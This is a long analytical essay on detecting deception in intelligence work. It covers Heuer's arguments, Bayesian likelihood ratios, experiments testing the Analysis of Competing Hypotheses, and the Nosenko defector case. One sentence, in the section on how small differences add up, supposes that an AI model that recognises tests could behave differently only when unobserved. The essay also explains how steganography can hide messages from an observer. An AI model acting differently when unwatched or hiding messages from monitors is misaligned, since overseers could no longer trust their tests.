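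Heuer used the result to show that worry about deception makes people see it where there is none. The result also suggests that the fabrications were more convincing than the real plans. If the two had simply looked alike, the targets would probably have believed similar numbers of each. They believed six of the ten plans, including all five fabrications, and a random choice of six would include all five only about 1 time in 42. The fabrications were likely more convincing because the forgers wrote what the enemy expected to read, while the real planners wanted to do something the enemy did not expect. However, ten cases are very few, and the collection may be missing some genuine plans that the enemy believed, because a forewarned enemy could have prevented the surprise.

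If this explanation is right, an analyst should be wary of judging a document genuine because it seems plausible to him. A forger has studied what the analyst finds plausible and written the document to match, which the author of a genuine plan has no reason to do.

### Why more spying and more suspicion may not help

In the last part of the 1981 article, Heuer questioned the usual answer to these problems, which was for intelligence services to collect more information. He accepted that American technical systems had become much better at answering specific questions, but thought they had contributed little to estimates of what other governments intended. He also cited experiments in which additional information generally made people more confident but not more accurate, because they fitted it into the view they already held.

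This conflicts less than it seems to with Jones's advice to examine a suspected fake through as many channels as possible. Jones wanted observations that would come out differently if the aircraft were plywood. Heuer called such evidence diagnostic, meaning that it is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals. His book gives a medical example: a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause a fever. Heuer agreed that highly diagnostic information improves judgement, but doubted that better collection would in practice supply enough of it to make much difference.

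Another common answer was to make analysts more alert to deception. Heuer thought this would help an analyst who had never seriously considered deception, but that alertness beyond that point could make things worse. An analyst who distrusts all his evidence has to rely more on what he already believes. Suppose he expects an attack in the south, and the enemy encourages that belief while preparing to attack in the north. If somebody warns him to watch for deception, he will suspect the reports of troops in the north, so he will throw out the true reports and keep the false ones. Heuer pointed out that a magician's audience is also alert, and that the magician uses this to control where it looks.

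Abraham Ben-Zvi, who had studied five surprise attacks including Pearl Harbor, recommended giving more weight to specific reports and less to general beliefs. In each case the victim had discounted reports of preparations for an attack because of a general belief about the attacker. Israel, for example, believed in 1973 that the Arab states would not attack while they lacked the airpower to control the skies. Heuer agreed that people are usually too slow to change their minds. But he objected that Ben-Zvi had not examined cases in which somebody had rightly dismissed alarming reports as manoeuvres or bluff, and that following this advice would produce more false alarms.

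Heuer's recommendations concerned how analysts use the evidence they have. He advised them to write out a full set of possible explanations and what they would expect to observe if each were true, a method he later developed into the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Because people struggle to see familiar facts in a new way, he also suggested having competing teams or a devil's advocate look at them. He proposed a permanent counterdeception staff for questions too big for one analyst, such as whether the Soviet Union had misled the United States about its missiles during arms negotiations. William Harris, who had coined the word "counterdeception", had pointed out that American counterintelligence belonged to the departments that ran human sources, and that analysts had no equivalent.

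Heuer's proposal for a staff to make the case for deception fits poorly with the rest of his article. He had warned that people in watch offices, who look for signs of an attack, tend to overestimate the chance of one because they think about it all day. Such a staff would presumably overestimate the chance of deception for the same reason. Heuer saw some of the difficulty, and wrote that the staff would have a delicate role and should not become an institutional devil's advocate. He presented his measures as suggestions and had no evidence that they worked. The experiments he cited give some reason for caution, since people often keep a bias after someone explains it and urges them to correct it.

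### A suspicion that nothing can refute

An interrogator who accepts Heuer's first claim will not trust a defector merely because his story checks out, since a good cover story would check out too. If the interrogator also forgets that honest people make mistakes, he will treat every contradiction as a slip by the defector's controllers. Both a clean story and a flawed one will then confirm his suspicion, and the defector will have no way to clear himself. Heuer warned that almost any evidence can be made to fit a deception, and that once an analyst assumes deception the hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation". His example was the CIA's treatment of Nosenko.

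The interrogator's reasoning is inconsistent. If finding a contradiction would make him more suspicious, then looking for one and not finding it must make him at least slightly less suspicious. Otherwise he would know before he started that his suspicion would rise, and he would have no reason to question the defector.

Heuer's advice about unproven hypotheses could encourage this mistake if somebody read only the first half of it. He says that analysts should not reject the possibility of deception until they have either disproved it or searched systematically for evidence of it and found none. He needs the second condition because nobody can disprove a deception of unlimited skill.

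Even if good deceptions leave little evidence in plain view, an empty search can count against deception. Heuer lists four reasons why an analyst may not see the evidence that a hypothesis predicts. The event may not have happened, it may not be observable, somebody may be concealing it, or nobody may have looked. Searching rules out the last reason. Searching in places that the deceiver could not easily control also makes concealment a less likely reason, and so makes it more likely that there was nothing to find. "Reject" is probably still too strong a word for what the analyst should then do. As in the earlier example of the hundred defectors, how far an empty search lowers the probability of deception depends on how likely the search was to succeed.

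The British faced this kind of problem when running their double agents. They worried that Germany had other spies in Britain, still uncaught, whom it could use to check the double agents' reports. They had some reason to worry. The German consul in New Orleans had recruited an agent, whom the British called Hittite, and told him to order late breakfasts at the Regent Palace Hotel in London, where a German contact would approach him. The British knew of no such contact, but that proved little, because a competent spy would have stayed hidden from them.

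The British learned more from secret sources. Masterman writes that these let them see their agents' reports going to Berlin and confirm that the Germans believed them. With a few exceptions, competing reports had less effect. A network of independent spies would probably have left some trace in these sources, and the Germans did not know that they needed to hide it. The British gradually concluded that they had controlled German espionage in Britain from the fall of France until their armies returned to France in 1944. Norman Holmes Pearson, an American who had worked with them in counterespionage, says in the foreword to Masterman's book that the Allies checked the German records after the war and found no reason to doubt this.

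Masterman claims much less for the months after the liberation of France, when so many people were crossing the Channel that nobody could be sure of catching every spy. He also regrets how long the British took to become confident that the Germans had no other sources in the country. If they had known this from the start, they could have deceived the Germans more boldly.

A search also needs a definite hypothesis. "This defector is part of some deception" is compatible with anything he might say. "The KGB sent him to protect a spy in the agency's Soviet division" is better, because it implies that his information should lead investigators away from that division. If his leads take them straight to a spy there, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis. An investigator can keep his suspicion by replacing the failed hypothesis with another, such as that the KGB sacrificed one spy to protect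 a more important one. Sometimes the replacement will be true. But if he does this whenever a hypothesis fails, he is defending the vague hypothesis again, and none of his searches can count against it.

A suspicion that nobody can settle also harms intelligence work. An internal CIA study of the "Monster Plot", the agency's nickname for a supposed Soviet master deception, quotes an April 1966 letter in which CIA officer Leonard McCoy complained of the "morbid effect" that the Nosenko case was having on intelligence collection against the Soviet Union.

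### How much Heuer claimed

Heuer called the accurate detection of deception "extraordinarily difficult" and said that no programme would ever eliminate the risk of being fooled, but he thought that gradual improvement might be possible. He did not say in the article or the book that nobody can tell deceptive evidence from genuine evidence. If two hypotheses give every available observation the same probability, no method of analysis can help anybody choose between them, but Heuer's advice to look for diagnostic evidence would make little sense if there were never any to find.

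Heuer held that most pieces of evidence fit several explanations, so an analyst can assemble a long list of facts in favour of almost any reasonable hypothesis. In the book he adds that a single item inconsistent with a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. Jones, who looked for the one respect in which an imitation fails, could have agreed, but Heuer was more doubtful that the analyst would recognise the item when it arrived.

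Heuer also thought the deceiver has his full advantage only when he wants to strengthen a belief the target already holds, which Heuer said was by far the most common kind of deception. A deceiver who has to change the target's mind is hindered by the same stubbornness that would otherwise help him. He can improve his chances by opening with strong evidence and quickly following it with more, but Heuer still considered such deceptions difficult.

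Heuer also reached a verdict on Nosenko, the defector whose case had divided the CIA. The Washington Times (2007), reviewing a book that argued the opposite, cites his 1987 article on why the agency finally judged Nosenko to be bona fide. Heuer had access to the whole file and based his account on five separate ways of testing a defector. He was not neutral. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he had feared by 1975 that his position in the dispute would keep him from advancing further in operations. But if he had thought that a false defector and an honest one would produce identical files, he would have had no reason to expect this file to show whether Nosenko was genuine.

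## When an anomaly is evidence of deception

An anomaly is evidence of deception only if it is more probable when there is deception than when there is none. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. An observation with a ratio above one makes deception more probable, and one with a ratio below one makes it less probable. Suppose nine in ten controlled defectors give two dates for the same promotion. If nine in ten genuine defectors do too, the ratio is one and an interrogator learns nothing from the mistake.

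How probable deception then becomes also depends on the base rate, meaning how common deception is among cases of this kind before anyone looks at the evidence. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a belief, combines the two most simply in terms of odds:

odds of deception after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 source in 100 is controlled, and that a given anomaly appears in 90% of controlled sources and 30% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Among 10,000 sources, 90 of the 100 controlled ones show the anomaly, but so do 2,970 of the 9,900 genuine ones. The anomaly therefore raises the probability that a source is controlled from 1% to about 3%. An interrogator who takes that probability to be 90%, because 90% of controlled sources show the anomaly, overestimates it about thirtyfold.

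If Whaley is right in the strongest sense and every controlled source shows the anomaly, the ratio rises only from 3 to 3.3, and the probability of control after one anomaly is still about 3%. The inevitability claim matters much more when a search finds no anomaly. With the original figures, 10% of controlled sources and 70% of genuine ones lack the anomaly, so its absence divides the odds of control by 7. If every controlled source had it, its absence would rule out control. Jones and Whaley were in effect arguing about the share of controlled sources that show the anomaly, here 90%. Heuer's remarks on accident and confusion concern the 30% of genuine sources that also show it.

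### Ten anomalies

If the interrogator finds ten such anomalies and they are independent, he multiplies the odds of control by 3 ten times, or by 59,049, which raises the probability of control to about 99.8%. The anomalies are independent if, among genuine sources and also among controlled sources, having one makes the others no more likely.

Anomalies often fail this test. If a clerk mistypes the year a defector began training, the defector's account may conflict with ten other documents about where he was and whom he knew. All ten conflicts come from one typing error, so they count as one anomaly, and the probability of control is still about 3%. The CIA's faulty transcripts of its early meetings with Nosenko created conflicts in this way.

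People are bad at allowing for overlap between clues. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using a formal method of analysis tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent. The tendency grew stronger when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

The interrogator also has to count the checks that turned up nothing. With the same assumptions, ten independent checks have these results:

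| Anomalies found in ten checks | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.8% |
| 9 | 2,812 | 97% |
| 8 | 134 | 57% |
| 7 | 6.4 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3% |

If an analyst made thirty-three checks, a genuine source would show about ten anomalies and a controlled source about thirty. If the file lists only the ten anomalies he found, its reader doesn't know how many checks he made and so cannot tell which kind of source they suggest.

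All these figures depend on the assumption that 30% of genuine sources show a given anomaly, and an intelligence service will rarely know that rate well. If the true rate is 60%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and a source who shows all ten of ten independent anomalies has about a 37% probability of being controlled, instead of 99.8%. Two careful interrogators could agree on every fact in a file and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks genuine sources show anomalies twice as often as the other does.

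### Heuer's matrix

Heuer devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to help analysts weigh evidence against several explanations at once, which few people can do in their heads. He sets out its eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book:

1. A group of analysts with different backgrounds lists the possible hypotheses, preferably no more than seven.
2. They list the evidence and arguments for and against each, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but have not seen.
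3. They draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Taking one row at a time, they mark whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant.
4. They reconsider the wording of the hypotheses and delete items that do not help to separate them.
5. They read down each column and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
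6. They ask how the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. They report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones they do not favour.
8. They name future events that would change their minds.

Heuer illustrates the table with made-up evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that he will not retaliate is consistent with every hypothesis, because he might say so in any case. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

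Heuer accounts for deception in the third and sixth steps of his method. In the third, analysts can add a scale showing how easily someone could fake or conceal each item of evidence. In the sixth, when they test the conclusion, they should ask whether the foreign government knows about their sources and has the motive and means to deceive them.

Heuer also suggests that analysts can replace the marks with numbers by asking, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. This would give them the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. But he presents it as an optional refinement, and counting marks can give a very different answer from Bayes' rule. In the worked example, an analyst would mark the single anomaly as consistent with control and, since most genuine sources lack it, might mark it as inconsistent with being genuine. Only the genuine hypothesis would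 then have a mark against it, so the analyst would favour control, although its probability is only 3%. The analyst could enter the base rate as an item of evidence, but the eight steps include no reminder to do so. Heuer did insist that the analyst, not the matrix, should make the decision.

Counting only the evidence against a hypothesis can also mislead analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, imagine one hypothesis that four items strongly support and one strongly contradicts, and another that four items hardly bear on and one mildly contradicts. Under the version of the rule that agencies teach, the second hypothesis ranks higher because its inconsistency score is lower. They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science proceeds by refuting theories. A single black swan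 refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a single awkward fact seldom refutes a claim about one particular case, such as "this defector is controlled".

### The false-positive rate

Stech and Elsässer thought that Heuer's procedure could make analysts easier to deceive. They feared that analysts would judge from the evidence how likely each hypothesis seemed, without asking how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false. That frequency is the false-positive rate, which is 30% in the worked example. A deceiver can exploit this by faking evidence that people associate with a particular activity but that also occurs without it.

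They give the example of an analyst who detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. He associates krypton with uranium enrichment and concludes that the country probably has a nuclear weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so in a country with many pipelines it may be common. (Krypton is in fact a sign of reprocessing used reactor fuel rather than of enrichment, but the argument works equally well with the correction.)

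Stech and Elsässer don't put numbers on this, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the country has a programme, and would detect krypton 90% of the time if it did. If pipeline testing would lead him to detect krypton 60% of the time even without a programme, detecting it raises the probability to about 14%. In a country with hardly any pipelines, where the false-positive rate might be 3%, the same detection would raise it to about 77%.

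The country might also release krypton on purpose, as an easy way to frighten its neighbours. An analyst would then be about equally likely to detect the gas whether the programme was real or a bluff, so detecting more of it would not help him decide which it was. He would need evidence that is hard to produce without a real programme.

Their revised procedure adds deception to the list of hypotheses and has analysts estimate how probable each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. For military problems, they wrote software that generates an opponent's possible plans and ranks the observations each plan would produce by their likelihood ratio. The ranking shows which observations the opponent would most need to hide, which he might fake, and which would be useless to either side. It also identifies events whose absence would be informative.

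The software leaves base rates out of the ranking, which is reasonable because an analyst can decide which observation is worth collecting without them. Reaching a conclusion does require them, and Stech and Elsässer had to choose the starting probabilities themselves when they reconstructed the Battle of Midway.

Heuer's text gives some support to both sides of this argument. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally point out in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis* that an analyst can reasonably take "consistent" to mean that the evidence would be likely if the hypothesis were true. That is half of the likelihood ratio, and filling in the rest of the row, for the other hypotheses, supplies something like the other half. They think analysts will ask the wrong question when the evidence looks like a cause of the event. For example, a dictator's anger looks like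 a cause of war, so an analyst tends to ask how likely war is given the anger, instead of how likely the anger would be if war were coming and if it were not.

Pope and his colleagues also object to the fourth step, in which analysts throw out weak evidence. Twenty independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, together multiply the odds by about 38. A deceiver will concentrate on faking or hiding the strong indicators and may not bother with the weak ones. An analyst who keeps only the strong indicators may be left with the evidence the deceiver tampered with.

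### One broken sensor or a coordinated deception

Stech and Elsässer advise looking for consistent patterns across channels to tell a local fault from a coordinated deception. This makes sense because the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the whole set of observations is under each hypothesis.

Suppose two sensors watch a harbour, and each misses the ships there on 10% of ordinary days. If an adversary is hiding the ships, both sensors miss them on 80% of days. When we know only that one sensor detected no ships, the likelihood ratio in favour of deception is between 8 and 10. When neither sensor detects ships and their ordinary failures are independent, the ratio is 80, because both would fail by chance on only 1% of ordinary days. But if storms raise the rate at which both fail together to 8% of ordinary days, the ratio is only 10.

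An analyst therefore needs to know how often honest channels fail together, as well as how often each one fails. Someone who has watched the harbour for years may be able to estimate this roughly. An analyst with a new sensor has to guess, and his conclusion could be wrong by a factor of eight even if he does everything else correctly. Stech and Elsässer accept that analysts still need this kind of experience when they use their tools.

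### Testing the method

Intelligence agencies adopted Heuer's method before anyone had tested it much. Mandel and colleagues observe that the American government's handbook for analysts calls it "highly effective" when there is a large amount of data, without citing evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) points to some early support, a January 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less formal approaches and reported a significant advantage. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Paul Lehner and colleagues tested whether it made people less inclined to favour evidence for what they already believed. It helped people without analytical experience, but not those who had some. The study had only 24 participants, and the experienced ones showed less bias to begin with.

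The most direct test on working analysts is by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned fifty British intelligence analysts, most fairly new to the job, either to use the method after half a day's training or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and which of those characteristics the man had.

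If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the man's most likely tribe is the Conda, with a probability of 46%. Someone who multiplies the twelve likelihoods correctly but ignores the sizes of the tribes will choose the Acanda, who make up only 5% of the population.

Nine of the 25 analysts using Heuer's method chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only three of the 25 who used the method took the base rates into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not. Trained analysts paid more attention to which clues were diagnostic, but they often departed from the procedure. Their training required them to base their choice solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, but only five did so. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which was probably sensible. Nine of the 25 wrote a final conclusion that did not match their own table.

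The 2018 paper by Mandel and colleagues reports on the same fifty analysts, so it is not a separate confirmation. Analysts who used the method were much better at judging which clues were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the other analysts. But among those who used the method, rating clues well had almost no connection with getting the probabilities right. Their probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but neither group was close to the 100% that logic requires.

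Averaging worked better. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across all fifty analysts, the error fell by 61%. Averaging random numbers also reduces error, so the analysts' knowledge doesn't explain all of the improvement, but averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when it was applied to the real judgments.

In both papers, the analysts did not have to consider whether the evidence was deceptive, because the researchers told them that the captured man had taken a truth serum. They were also given exact percentages, which real cases rarely provide. Karvetski and Mandel used a somewhat more realistic task. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which they had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist, using vague terms such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. People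 who used Heuer's method did no better on any of several tests of consistent reasoning, and they gave weight to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), which tested the method on 159 people playing expert witnesses, still describes the empirical support for it as limited. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, makes the broader criticism that Heuer treated bad analysis as a psychological problem and neglected errors of logic. The tribe experiment supports this criticism to some extent, since ignoring a base rate is an error of logic and training in the method did nothing to prevent it.

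Heuer's central idea, which also underlies the likelihood ratio, is correct: evidence matters only insofar as it helps distinguish between the hypotheses. His procedure for applying this idea has done poorly in the larger experiments. But nobody in those experiments was trying to deceive the analysts, so they don't show whether listing deception as a hypothesis helps people catch it.

### When no test can help

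Even an analyst who knows every probability and makes no errors cannot distinguish between hypotheses that give every available observation the same probability. Every likelihood ratio is then one, so no amount of questioning changes the odds.

The same reasoning covers cases where the hypotheses differ a little. Any test amounts to choosing a set of observations that will make the analyst say "controlled". If controlled and genuine sources are equally common, he is right half the time by guessing. He improves on this by half the difference between the probability that a controlled source produces something in the set and the probability that a genuine one does. The largest difference he can obtain by choosing the set well is called the total variation distance, D. It runs from 0, when the hypotheses are indistinguishable, to 1, when no observation is possible under both. His best possible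 test is therefore right with probability:

(1 + D) / 2

In the worked example, the best set contains only the anomaly, so D is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the best test is right 80% of the time. If D were 0.02, the best test would be right 51% of the time, and no training or software could improve on that without new evidence.

The formula assumes equal base rates. If only 1 source in 100 is controlled, the analyst will be right 99% of the time by calling everyone genuine, but only about 70% of the time by accusing everyone with the anomaly. He may still prefer to investigate the sources with the anomaly, because missing a spy can do far more harm than questioning an honest man.

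D can be zero even though a deceiver does something that an honest person does not. The computer scientist Christian Cachin showed this in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998). Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent so that nobody suspects it is there. Cachin compared the probabilities of the innocent material with those of the material carrying a hidden message, using relative entropy, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical. He called a system perfectly secure if its relative entropy is zero. An observer who sees everything that passes between the two parties can then only guess whether they are communicating secretly.

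He also showed that such a system can exist. A prisoner might regularly send his sister random strings of 0s and 1s for a game they play. Before his arrest, they agreed on a secret random string of 0s and 1s. To send a message, he writes it in 0s and 1s and changes each digit wherever the secret string has a 1. His sister reverses the changes. Because each secret digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each digit he sends is too, whatever the message. A guard who reads every letter sees strings with exactly the same probabilities as the innocent ones.

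The prisoner is deceiving the guard, and the letters contain no incongruity for the guard to find. Cachin's result shows that a deception can be perfect in everything the observer sees, even if the observer has unlimited skill and computing power. A defender of the inevitability claim can reply that somebody could have overheard the two agreeing on the secret string, or could search the sister's house, but that evidence would come from outside the letters.

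The example works because strings of random digits are easy to imitate perfectly. To hide a message in a photograph equally well, the sender would need to know exactly how probable every pattern of pixels is in ordinary photographs, and nobody does. A defector's life story is even harder to fake perfectly. Zero difference is possible in principle but unrealistic for most deceptions, so the deceiver has to hope that the remaining difference is too small to detect.

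### How small differences add up

A small difference can become decisive if the observer sees it often enough. Statisticians measure evidence with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which lets them add the evidence from each observation instead of multiplying ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and multiplying the odds by 1,000 takes about 6.9 nats.

Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 50% of genuine agents' reports and 57% of those that an enemy service writes for a double agent. If both kinds are equally common, someone classifying a single report will be right at most 53.5% of the time. Each of the enemy's reports provides, on average, about 0.01 nats of evidence that the enemy wrote it. If the reports are independent, about 690 of them provide an average of 6.9 nats. That multiplies the odds that the enemy controls the agent by about 1,000, which raises the probability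 from 1% to about 91%. Luck could easily make the actual factor 25 or 40,000. With equal base rates, a test that used all 690 reports would be right about 97% of the time.

This is the best mathematical argument for Jones and Whaley's position. If a deceiver leaves any constant difference, however faint, someone who keeps watching and knows what to measure will eventually detect it. The agent in the example would have to write weekly for thirteen years to produce 690 observations, but a computer network or a fraudulent trader might produce that many in a morning.

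The calculation depends on the difference staying constant. If the enemy service learns how its reports differ and corrects them, each report may carry only half as much evidence as the one before. The total would then never exceed 0.02 nats however many reports arrive, and that raises the odds by only about 2%. An AI model that recognises tests could behave differently only when it is not being tested, and repeating the tests would then add no evidence.

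The observer must also know how honest sources behave, with an error smaller than the difference he is looking for. Suppose he has the honest rate wrong, and genuine agents from a certain region use the phrase in 57% of their reports. After 690 reports from one of them, he will think the odds that the agent is controlled have risen a thousandfold, even though the agent is honest. More data makes this error worse, turning a slight misunderstanding of honest people into near certainty that one of them is lying.

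### Who has the advantage

The deceiver has the advantage when he needs to succeed only once, through a channel he controls, and when honest evidence of the same kind varies a lot. A forged plan of attack fits this description well. The target sees a single document, has few genuine enemy plans to compare it with, and must decide within days. Any incongruity in the document may be about as likely in a genuine plan as in a forged one. If such forgeries are also rare, most documents that arouse suspicion will be genuine.

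The observer has the advantage when the deceiver must keep producing evidence, some of it through channels the deceiver cannot control, and the observer has good records of what honest behaviour looks like in those channels. For example, a dummy airfield may have to look active on photographs, radar and radio every day for six months. The deceiver's staff can make each day convincing, but the enemy can compare all 180 days with the records of its own airfields, and the staff do not know which comparison it will make.

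Most intelligence cases lie in between. A defector questioned for months gives his interrogators many observations, but these come from one man's memory and often from the same few documents, so far fewer of them are independent than the length of the file suggests. The interrogators may also have met only a handful of genuine defectors from the same service. They can learn more by finding out how often honest defectors get things wrong than by finding another mistake in this one's story.

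## The Nosenko defection and its hundreds of anomalies

Yuri Nosenko, a mid-level KGB officer, approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and defected in early 1964. The CIA officers responsible for him decided that the KGB had sent him. They confined him, interrogated him, and found hundreds of gaps and contradictions in his story. Other CIA officers later reviewed the same material and concluded that he was a genuine defector.

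Heuer returned to the case in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987). He had played no part in handling or analysing it, but his job in the late 1960s had required him to follow it, and he later reviewed the files, which included six major studies of whether Nosenko was genuine.

### From Geneva to solitary confinement

Nosenko was the son of a Soviet minister of shipbuilding. He joined naval intelligence in 1949 and moved to the KGB in 1953. By his own account, he then worked in Moscow against American journalists, military attachés, diplomats and tourists. In Geneva, where he was security officer to a Soviet disarmament delegation, he agreed to work secretly for the CIA but said he did not want to leave his wife and child.

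Tennent Bagley, one of the CIA officers who met Nosenko, at first thought him genuine. Bagley changed his mind after returning to headquarters and reading what Anatoliy Golitsyn had told the agency. Golitsyn was a KGB officer who had defected in Helsinki six months before Nosenko's approach. Nosenko had discussed some of the same matters but made them sound less alarming. Bagley and his colleagues concluded that the KGB had sent Nosenko to draw investigators away from Golitsyn's leads.

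Nosenko returned to Geneva in January 1964 and said he wanted to defect at once. He also said he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had once lived in the Soviet Union and had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier. He assured the Americans that the KGB had nothing to do with Oswald or the assassination.

The CIA brought Nosenko to the United States in February and confined him in April. It later moved him to a specially built unit at Camp Peary, its training site in Virginia. His interrogators were so sure of his guilt that they largely ignored his information and tried to make him admit that he had never held the jobs he claimed. They also used the polygraph to frighten him, which made it useless for detecting lies.

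In February 1967, Bagley submitted an 835-page report on Nosenko, which colleagues called the "Thousand Pager". Over the next fourteen years, the CIA kept returning to the question:

| Date | Study | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February 1967 | Bagley's "Thousand Pager" | KGB control |
| February 1968 | The "Green Book", a 407-page edition of Bagley's report | KGB control |
| October 1968 | Bruce Solie, Office of Security | Bona fide |
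| January 1969 | Three officers of the Soviet Bloc Division | Bona fide, by two to one |
| 1976 | John Hart, recalled from retirement | Bona fide |
| August 1981 | Jack Fieldhouse, answering a new study by Bagley | Bona fide |

Richard Helms, who ran the agency for much of this period, gave Bagley a medal for unmasking Nosenko and, about four years later, gave Solie one for rehabilitating him.

The four-to-two majority of verdicts in Nosenko's favour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers worked largely from the same interrogations and the later ones knew what their predecessors had decided. Solie questioned Nosenko in a friendly way for nine months, which gave him the chance to develop a single coherent story. That was a sensible way to repair the damage from the hostile interrogation, but it would also have helped a false defector repair his cover story.

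### Hundreds of discrepancies and fourteen that mattered

The three officers who reported in January 1969 began with different opinions of Nosenko. If any one of them considered an anomaly important, the other two had to address it. They quickly agreed that most of the discrepancies in Bagley's report were insignificant, and between them they named only fourteen significant ones.

Under this rule, the three dropped an anomaly only if none of them wanted to keep it. One of them had been a leading advocate of the theory that Nosenko was part of a large Soviet deception, so it is unlikely that the other two simply threw out the inconvenient evidence. After they had studied the fourteen, the advocate still voted for KGB control, but with much less confidence. One officer who had at first believed that the KGB sent Nosenko changed his mind.

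The officers found that they could give non-sinister explanations for the fourteen anomalies, but they did not show that the anomalies were innocent. Someone can nearly always think of an innocent explanation for an oddity, and nobody had measured how often honest defectors produce such oddities.

Bagley's larger count of anomalies was no better as evidence. Nosenko answered questions about his life and work for years, and many of the discrepancies in his answers probably had a common cause. If he had exaggerated the importance of one job, for example, he would have failed many questions about what a man in that job should know.

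### The Oswald file

Nosenko said that he had dealt with Oswald's case when Oswald arrived in the Soviet Union and had reviewed the file after the assassination. He also said that the KGB had judged Oswald unstable and taken no interest in him.

Nosenko's interrogators found both parts of his account suspicious. Oswald had been a radar operator in the US Marines, and he told an American consul in Moscow that he had offered to tell the Soviets what he knew. The CIA believed that the KGB would normally question such a man. In *Deception*, Epstein (1989) stressed the letters and Embassy reports that made Nosenko's account hard to believe. It also seemed too convenient that a KGB officer already in contact with the CIA had handled the file American investigators most wanted to see.

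The coincidence is smaller than it first appears. From 1958, Nosenko was deputy chief of the section that worked against American and British tourists, and Oswald arrived as a tourist in 1959. By the time of the assassination, he was a deputy chief in the Tourist Department. If he really held these posts, he was one of the few KGB officers likely to see the file. He had also approached the CIA seventeen months before the assassination, so Oswald cannot have been the original reason for sending him.

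His claim that the KGB had no interest in Oswald is harder to explain. He may have seen only part of the file and spoken as if he had mastered it, or the KGB may have ignored its usual procedures. But if the KGB had invented the story, it could easily have invented a better one, such as that officers had questioned Oswald briefly and found him useless. That would have matched what the CIA expected and still cleared the KGB. However, a KGB officer writing the cover story might have feared that admitting to any interview would invite questions about what else had happened.

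The US House Select Committee on Assassinations took up the question in 1978. Its staff report, *Oswald in the Soviet Union*, describes how hard it was to find anyone who could check Nosenko's account. The committee questioned two former KGB officers about the agency's usual procedures, but neither had worked in Nosenko's directorate, and one had outdated information. Nosenko told the committee that the KGB had kept Oswald under extensive surveillance, although he had denied this in 1964. The committee's final report concluded that he had lied about Oswald in 1964, in 1978, or both.

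The change in his story is a real contradiction, but it is poor evidence that the KGB controlled him. By 1978, Nosenko had lived in the United States for fourteen years and was an American citizen. If he had been repeating a prepared story, he would have had good reason to stick to it.

### The date he joined

Nosenko gave his interrogators many different dates for joining the KGB and different accounts of how he joined. The sinister interpretation is that he had learned another person's biography, or an invented one, because a man would remember how he joined a secret service.

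The CIA had an unusually good way to check this part of Nosenko's story. Peter Deriabin, who defected in February 1954, had been a KGB personnel officer in Moscow when Nosenko said he joined. Deriabin questioned him in person in the summer of 1965 and found his account unconvincing. Deriabin's expertise should count for something here because he had worked in the office at the time in question, though some other offices he described might have changed since he left.

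A false defector should find the date he joined the service one of the easiest parts of his cover story, because his controllers would choose it, give him a few supporting details, and test him until he could repeat them. A real officer with a poor memory, or with something embarrassing to hide about his early career, has nobody to correct him. Nosenko's father was an important man, so Nosenko may not have joined in the usual way, and he may have preferred not to say so. He had also been in confinement for more than a year when Deriabin questioned him.

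This argument assumes that the KGB would have prepared Nosenko well, since a badly prepared agent could also get his dates wrong. But the people who thought he was a false defector usually credited the KGB with a deception involving about a dozen sources over several years, and a service capable of that is unlikely to have forgotten to settle on the date he joined.

### The meaning of "zamestitel"

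Nosenko described himself as a *zamestitel*, which his interrogators took to mean "deputy". They expected him to know what the second-in-command of an office would know. When he did not, they concluded that he had never held the post.

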